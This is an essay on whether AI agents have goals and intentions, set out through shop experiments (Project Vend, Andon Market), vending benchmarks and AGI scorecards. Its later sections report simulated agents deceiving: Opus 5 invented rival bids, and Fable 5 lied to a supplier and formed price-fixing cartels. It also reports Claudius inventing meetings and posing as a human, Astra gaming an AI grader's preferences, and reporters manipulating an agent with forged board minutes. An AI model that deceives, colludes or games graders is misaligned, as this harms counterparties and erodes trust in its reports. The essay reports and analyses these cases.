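The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a strategy for predicting behaviour that he called the intentional stance. An observer treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and expects it to act accordingly. For example, a chess player can expect a program to take her undefended queen without knowing anything about its code. Dennett held that if this strategy reliably predicts a system's behaviour, there is no further question about whether the system really has beliefs and desires. The evidence that a shop agent wants to make a profit would then be that assuming so predicts its choices better than any rival description, even in situations nobody planned for.

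Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action, treated an intention as a commitment that shapes later choices. A shopkeeper who decides on Monday to stop giving discounts doesn't reconsider each time a customer asks. She works out what the decision requires, such as new price labels, and rejects plans that conflict with it, such as a half-price Friday. She can change her mind, but she needs a reason. A chess program that recalculates from scratch on every move could meet Dennett's criterion but not Bratman's, because its earlier decisions don't constrain its later ones. Evidence that a language-model agent has intentions in Bratman's sense would be a decision that still constrains it long after the conversation that produced it.

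Neither philosopher requires an agent to invent its own aim. Ali Minai does require an agent to generate its objectives internally, but the shops can't show whether one can, because in each shop somebody has told the agent to make money.

### A month of tungsten cubes

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the company and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop had a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The prompt included instructions to generate profits and a warning that the model would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The agent, called Claudius by the staff, could search the web, talk to customers on Slack, change prices and ask Andon Labs' workers to restock the fridge for an hourly fee. It also kept notes because it could not process the shop's full history at once. The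 customers were real, but Andon Labs secretly played the wholesalers.

Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual products and refused to sell harmful items, but it lost money. A customer offered $100 for six cans of the soft drink Irn-Bru, which cost $15 online, and Claudius said it would keep the request in mind. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube and others joined in, it bought a large batch of metal cubes and priced them below cost. This caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. Claudius also gave discounts to customers who pressed for them and sometimes gave goods away.

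The agent's behavior fits a desire to please whoever is writing to it better than a desire to make a profit, which predicts little of what it did. Wanting to please would explain the discounts and the free cube, but not the failure to sell the Irn-Bru, since that sale would also have pleased the customer.

Claudius did worse on Bratman's test. An employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff. Claudius said this was a good point and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

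At the end of March, the agent also invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, then claimed to be a person who would deliver orders in a blue blazer. Its notes recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place. Anthropic doesn't know what set this off. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from staff.

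### Checklists and a chief executive

The shop improved after Anthropic changed both the model and the tools. Anthropic's second report, also titled *Project Vend* (2025), covers a phase that used Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. Claudius now had customer records, a web browser, reminders, payment links and an inventory system that showed what it had paid for each item. The business expanded to New York and London, and few weeks still ended in a loss.

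Anthropic counts a checklist among the most effective changes. Its prompts required Claudius to research a new product's price and delivery time before quoting either. In Bratman's terms, the engineers had made the commitment and written it into the instructions, so the model received it with every request and didn't have to remember it.

A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive and helped less. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. It ran on the same model as Claudius, so it shared many of its weaknesses.

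People could still talk the agents into bad deals. The two agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 law bans onion futures. Claudius also offered someone $10 an hour to guard the fridge, well below California's minimum wage. When Anthropic gave the Wall Street Journal's newsroom a machine to test, reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its whole stock and the machine went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). One reporter used forged board minutes. In this case, real-world input made the agent's decisions worse because it could not tell which information to trust.

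Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) in June that he doubted humans could do much better than the office agent now does. This is a founder's impression, and the customers may have become easier to deal with, since Anthropic had already noticed that its staff were tiring of haggling.

### A shop with a lease

In 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a real shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a credit card and two human employees to manage. Luna runs on a Claude model.

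bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says that Luna found painters on Yelp, briefed them by phone and paid them. It also ordered too many kinds of scented candle and left the shop short of staff at its busiest time of the weekend. Early losses came to about $13,000. Luna calculated that the shop had to earn about $500 a day to break even, and the rent alone is about $250 a day.

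In August, Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it had written until it was reminded. An agent that adopts a rule and then forgets it plainly fails Bratman's test. But Luna applied the rule once reminded, which suggests that it had lost the record of its commitment rather than given up the commitment.

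Fortune describes Andon Labs' shops as having no human decision-makers, but bzh.life says the company legally employs the staff and its team handles personnel matters. According to Slashdot, a visitor from the news site SFGate found no customers in the shop by September.

Missing data doesn't obviously explain these troubles. Luna can see the shop through its security cameras, and it has sales figures and photographs from the staff. It may still miss things that a person behind the counter would notice, but human shopkeepers also order too much of some products, including candles.

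### A simulated year

Simulated shops allow fairer comparisons between models. *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Petersson and his co-founder Axel Backlund, has an agent run a simulated vending machine. Each step is simple, so a failure is more likely to come from losing track of the task than from a hard problem. The agents' performance often got worse over long runs.

The current version lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. Agents start with $500. The score is their final bank balance, averaged over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In February 2026, Futurism reported just under $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro and just over $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 took the lead in July with $11,182, according to the Japanese news digest TechFeed. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000,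 so Opus 5's balance was about 18% of that.

In October, *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) set a larger problem, in which one agent runs 20 simulated vending machines for 180 days, starting with 40,000 yuan. The simulator bases demand on the sales records of 99 real machines. Deliveries take three days, food expires, and every visit to a machine costs money. The researchers compared five language models with a simple program that restocks weekly to targets based on the last 30 days of sales.

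| Operator | Final net assets, thousand yuan (mean) | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 34 |
| Simple program | 211 | – |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 42 |

The program used only information that the agents could also see, so a lack of data can't explain why four of the five models did worse. Cell biologists got a similar result when simple addition outperformed their deep networks.

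The agents also didn't get steadily better with experience. Daily growth was lower near the end than near the start in 13 of the 15 runs, though Shi and colleagues caution that the weather and stock levels had also changed. On day 163, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product to each of four machines when the warehouse held only three units. It corrected the order, then made the same four requests on day 168. It could have recorded the correction in its notebook, which lasted the whole run. In another run, Kimi K3 ordered 80 more units of a product that had not sold for a month, with 2,158 already in the warehouse.

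### Ability and effort

An agent that does badly may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these by testing a model on the parts of a task before giving it the whole. They define goal-directedness as

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀).

Here R is the agent's average result on the whole task, R₀ is the average result of acting at random, and R* is the result the agent would get if it fully used its abilities.

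In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%. The researchers first ask the model to estimate one block's height and record its error. They then simulate an agent that makes errors of that size and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest. R* is that agent's average tower height. Suppose random towers average 15 centimetres, R* is 17 and the real model averages 16.5. The model's goal-directedness is its gain over random divided by the simulated agent's gain, which is 1.5 / 2, or 0.75. A model that is poor at measuring can still score 1 if it does as well as its errors allow.

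Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and most scored below 1. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each only once. Conversation length doesn't fully explain this, because the Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one by one in a single conversation. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little.

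The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the two highest scorers, also ran the shop as Claudius. Stacking five blocks may be too short a task to show whether a model will keep pursuing a goal for a month, and it doesn't involve customers asking for discounts, as running the shop did.

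*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) did include distractions. Its agent coped when the researchers altered a task without making it harder, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behaviour. This is closer to what happened in the office, where each customer had their own goal.

### Hours of software work

Language models have become much better at long tasks in software. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, times skilled people on a set of mostly programming tasks and then has AI agents attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve of the form

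p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If β were 1, an agent with a 12-hour horizon would complete three-quarters of 4-hour tasks and a quarter of 36-hour tasks.

METR's January 2026 table gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its test set contains too few tasks of that length. A correction in March also lowered recent models' figures by up to 20%. The horizon measures how long the tasks would take a person, so it doesn't show that an agent has stayed on task for 16 hours.

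Even with these caveats, the increase is large. A programming agent gets its feedback from software, without a body or a physical sensor, so the increase is good evidence that sustained work towards a goal doesn't depend on physical data. But a programming agent is given its goal at the start, and usually nobody tries to talk it out of that goal, as Claudius's customers did.

Even a capable model can mistake the goal. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI online, reviewed GPT-6.2 Astra in late November and judged it very intelligent but very unwise. He found that it could solve extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what the user wanted. He also found that it tended to do more than the user had asked and to aim for whatever an AI grader would score highly. The media company Every reported that Astra stopped too soon when asked to build complete programs. OpenAI's Sam Altman conceded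 that the new models needed more work to make them "nice to work with".

These are users' impressions, and users disagree. Several mathematicians and programmers praised the model. On one alignment test, Astra scored 37.6%, four times the previous best, partly because it asked for permission before acting. But the criticism is consistent with Astra's perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, where the prompt told it to win and the game's rules defined winning. A user's request leaves much of the goal unstated, and Astra could often have learned the rest by asking.

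### Aims that come from training

Weak memory explains some of the failures, such as Luna's forgotten policy, but not the decisions that Claudius got wrong within a single conversation. Anthropic suspects that training a model to be helpful made it behave like a friend who wants to be nice. Everitt and colleagues similarly suggest that models in their experiment with blocks may have skipped measurements because companies trained them to keep answers short and finish promptly, aims that the prompt didn't mention.

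Later models have had the opposite fault in simulations. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 invented rival suppliers' bids while earning a record balance. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes Claude Fable 5 lying to a supplier about a cheaper competitor and planning to make a rival dependent on it for stock. In other simulated businesses, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Assuming that the model wants the highest balance predicts this behaviour well, so these models pass Dennett's test, which Claudius failed. They may have treated the simulation as a game in which lying harms nobody, and might behave differently with real suppliers.

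Claude Opus 4.8 came between these and the earlier deceptive models. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no deception and fewer cartels than with earlier models, but also lower earnings. Deception had been common in Opus 4.6 and 4.7, disappeared in Opus 4.8 and returned in Fable 5, all within a few months and in models from one company. The models' knowledge of the world is unlikely to have shrunk and grown on that schedule, so a change in how Anthropic trained them to behave is a better explanation. But the models differed in other ways too, so a cleaner test would be to train two copies of one model towards different standards of conduct and give both the same shop.

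## Scoring AI against ten human abilities

Luna, the agent that ran a shop in San Francisco, forgot a staff policy it had written. More cameras would not have prevented that, so current AI may lack something besides real-world and multimodal data. One way to find out is to test AI on each human ability, as Hendrycks, Song and colleagues did in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). The paper defines an AGI as an AI with at least the range and level of mental ability of an educated adult, and scores each system out of 100.

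### Ten abilities, ten points each

The ten abilities come from research on human intelligence. People who do well on one vocabulary test tend to do well on others, but their vocabulary scores are a weaker predictor of how well they judge musical pitch. Psychologists use such correlations to sort tests into groups, and treat each group as a measure of one ability. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which draws on about a century of this work, has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

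Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten broad abilities, made each worth 10 points and divided those points among narrower tests. One test of memory storage is to repeat a phone number after 48 hours' worth of other experience. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Points GPT-5 missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 | 1 |
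| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Working memory | Holding information in mind during a task | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge quickly without inventing it | 4 | 4 | 6 |
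| Visual processing | Interpreting and making images and video | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 | 43 |

### The points GPT-5 missed

Sight and hearing account for 10 of GPT-5's 43 missing points. Long-term memory accounts for 16 and speed for 7, a total of 23. By this count, most of the shortfall is in abilities that more pictures and sound would not obviously help.

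The detailed scores raise the number of missed points that involve sight or sound, because tests of other abilities also use pictures and sound. All 6 points that GPT-5 missed on working memory were for tasks that used sound, images or both. It missed 2 points for working out hidden rules, where half the puzzles come as text and half as pictures. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) report in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that leading models score 15 to 40 points higher on such puzzles when they are in words. GPT-5 also missed 2 points for fluent recall, probably for naming pictures and drawing designs at speed. These points bring the total to 20.

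Another 15 points have little to do with the senses: 10 for memory storage, 4 for inventing facts and 1 for adapting when a rule changes. The remaining 8, for speed and culture, may or may not depend on the senses, since some of those tests use images or sound.

A model that loses points on visual tasks has not necessarily been trained on too few images. GPT-5 had presumably learned from a vast number of them. Khoja and Hiscott describe an engineer who enlarged some visual puzzles without changing their logic, and the models' performance fell sharply. They blame perception and expect ordinary engineering to improve it. For hearing, they recommend better data, such as recordings with clearly labelled accents. But they also note that voice models from a start-up, Sesame AI, outperformed those of the largest companies, which suggests that hearing had been a low priority for those companies.

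Of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4, 12 came from tasks with images or sound, and 17 came from reading, writing, mathematics and reasoning. Handling more kinds of data therefore produced less than half of the improvement.

### What a newer model might score

Nobody appears to have scored a 2026 model on the ten abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues' project website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still uses the scores from the 2025 study.

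Newer models may well earn some of the missing points. The point for adaptation requires fewer than 15 errors on a card-sorting test in which the player has to infer an unstated rule and notice when it changes. Hendrycks and colleagues relate this test to ARC-AGI-3, which the best models have since almost completed. For full marks on perception, a system must judge more than 85% of the IntPhys 2 videos correctly, and V-JEPA 2 fell far short of that.

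The 10 points for memory storage depend on how an evaluator reads the rules. Each test must take place in a new session, with external tools such as internet search switched off. The rules don't specify whether a notebook built into the product is an external tool. If the notebook is allowed, an agent could write down a phone number and earn the point for remembering it by reading its note. Without the notebook, a model whose weights stay fixed after training would probably still score close to zero.

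### Weaknesses of the scorecard

A system can improve without earning more points. To earn the 2 points for visual reasoning, it must exceed 80% on each of five benchmarks. GPT-5 scored 70.8% on part of one of them, SPACE, up from 43.8% for GPT-4o, but the improvement earned no points. For perception, a system gets 2 points if it is proficient at one of five tasks and 4 if it is proficient at all five, so being proficient at four earns no more than being proficient at one.

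Equal weights are also a choice, as Hendrycks and colleagues admit. They add that a system with a total of 90 and no memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to averaging the ten scores because strengths can then make up for weaknesses. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 zero because it scores zero on memory storage. The paper instead combines the scores under a range of rules, from lenient to strict, and averages the results, which gives GPT-5 about 24%.

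Hendrycks and colleagues leave physical skills and touch out of their ten abilities because they want to measure the mind, not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". Their closest test to physical action is choosing the path a zipper should follow in a picture of an open suitcase. A robot that couldn't close the suitcase could still score 100%, so the total can't show whether general intelligence needs physical contact. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory of human abilities but gives sensory and motor abilities half the total weight, so a system with perfect reasoning and no senses or movement would score 50%.

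It is also doubtful whether a theory built on people's scores applies to machines. *AI Evaluation* (2014) distinguishes tasks, which are used for measurement, from abilities, which psychologists infer from results on those tasks, and asks whether ability tests are ready to be used on machines. The inference works for people partly because their abilities are correlated. Somebody who can solve competition algebra can nearly always remember yesterday's conversation, but GPT-5 scores full marks for mathematics and zero for storage. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that reasoning tests, which predict people's other abilities well, may not predict AI's. They cite studies in which models' capabilities rise with training compute, but that may show only that larger models do better at most things.

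The scorecard also includes no total score for a person. Scoring 100 requires top grades in American school exams and competition-level algebra, so many well-educated adults would presumably score lower.

### Levels, profiles and efficiency

Google DeepMind has proposed two other schemes. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues rank systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. An "emerging" AGI is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better, and a "competent" one at least matches the median skilled adult. There are three levels above these, and a system at the highest outperforms everyone. Physical ability makes a system more general, but AGI doesn't require it. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, notes that Morris and colleagues rated the leading language models as emerging and found no deployed system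 that was competent.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate profile of ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Motor movements count as a form of generation, so this scheme covers physical action, which the scorecard doesn't. Speed is not one of the ten because it depends partly on hardware and networks.

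Burnell and colleagues propose a stricter human baseline than the scorecard's. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would take the same tests as the AI system, under the same conditions, and the system's profile would show the share of them it beat on each faculty. So far the only profiles are of imaginary systems, because Burnell and colleagues consider the existing tests inadequate.

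In 2019, François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given its experience and built-in knowledge, rather than as a list of abilities. If two programs play chess equally well, but one needed a thousand games to learn and the other a hundred million, the first is more intelligent. The definition doesn't exclude physical skills, although the ARC tests he designed use only grid puzzles.

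Chollet's definition weakens the claim that real-world and multimodal data is what separates narrow AI from AGI. If a system needs far more data than a person to reach the same skill, supplying that data makes it more skilled without making it a more efficient learner. Broad experience may plausibly make later learning more efficient, as it seems to for a teenager learning to drive, but only if the system carries what it learned from one task over to the next.

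### Learning after training

Bakshi doubts that AI lacks only one ingredient of general intelligence. He lists 23 requirements, drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics, and argues that progress on one does not bring progress on the rest. He supports this with argument rather than experiment, and concedes that some of the 23 may reduce to others. It is still worth asking whether each leading rival explanation is really a shortage of data.

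Among the other proposed differences between narrow AI and AGI, learning after training has the most support. Hendrycks and colleagues test it as part of memory storage, the only ability on which GPT-5 scored zero. Khoja and Hiscott think it is the only shortfall that needs a breakthrough, one comparable to OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024. Khoja, who also co-wrote the scorecard paper, estimates a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. No system can score above 90 without memory storage, so his forecast depends on that breakthrough.

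Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, explains that training adjusts a network's weights to fit the current data, and nothing protects what the network learned from earlier data. For example, a tiny network might multiply two inputs by weights w₁ and w₂ and add the results. Task A requires an output of 2 for the inputs (1, 1), and task B requires 0 for the inputs (1, 0).

1. Both weights start at 0. Training on task A raises them equally, to 1 each, and the output is 2, as required.
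2. Training on task B lowers w₁ to 0. It leaves w₂ alone, because w₂ has no effect when its input is 0.
3. The network now gets task B right, but its output for task A has fallen to 1.

Training on both tasks together would have produced w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 2, which solve both. The network could have handled both tasks, but it lost one because it was trained on them in sequence. Erden describes the same pattern in real networks. Engineers can mix old examples into the new training to counter this, but the set of old examples keeps growing as long as the system learns.

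The difficulty of continual learning is only partly a lack of data. A network trained on everything at once would not need to learn later, but nobody can collect in advance what a customer will say next week. Erden attributes the problem to inefficient use of data rather than scarcity. Live contact with the world would supply new conversations, but the network would still have to learn from them without forgetting earlier ones. This problem is therefore separate from the gap in data acquisition, and it limits how much a system gains from closing that gap.

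Kriuk (2026) argues in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* that a general system must also be able to change its own structure. He says that a transformer, however large, does not become a decision tree when given a problem that suits one. This argument is less convincing, because a language model can write and run a decision tree as a program, much as Astra wrote separate programs for the parts of a maze game.

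### Memory, reliability and knowing one's limits

A system can also remember things by keeping records, without changing its weights. Many developers rely on long context windows, which let a model process a lot of text at once. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" that is expensive and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. Poor memory is the rival explanation that is hardest to restate as missing data, because the system had the data and lost it. But a better harness alone let Astra keep track of its ARC-AGI-3 games, so part of the memory problem may need only better engineering.

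Reliability is not one of the scorecard's ten abilities. Burnell and colleagues mention it as a source of uncertainty in measurement, since a system can produce very different results when it repeats a task, especially one with several steps. If a model completes a complicated task in six of ten attempts under identical conditions, it probably has the knowledge it needs, so missing information is a poor explanation for the four failures. More practice on similar tasks could still raise the success rate. Robustness is more closely connected to data, as Physical Intelligence's robots showed in unfamiliar homes.

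There is little evidence on how well AI systems know their limits. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the tests for metacognition and learning, and Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a contest to build new tests. The best available evidence is on how often models invent facts. In SimpleQA, models answer very specific questions without internet access, and a careful model should decline many of them. According to Khoja and Hiscott, GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30% of the questions, while Anthropic's Claude models did so much less often. To earn the scorecard's 4 points, a system must give false answers to fewer than 5%. On its own, that rule would also reward a system that declined every question.

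Both companies train their models on enormous amounts of text, so the difference between GPT-5 and Claude probably comes more from how they reward guessing than from how much text they use. Data can help here too, as it did when Ahmed and colleagues retrained medical models on blank and mismatched pictures. But the useful examples pair questions that a particular model gets wrong with an admission that it doesn't know. Engineers can't collect those from the world in advance, because they first have to build the model and find out where it fails.
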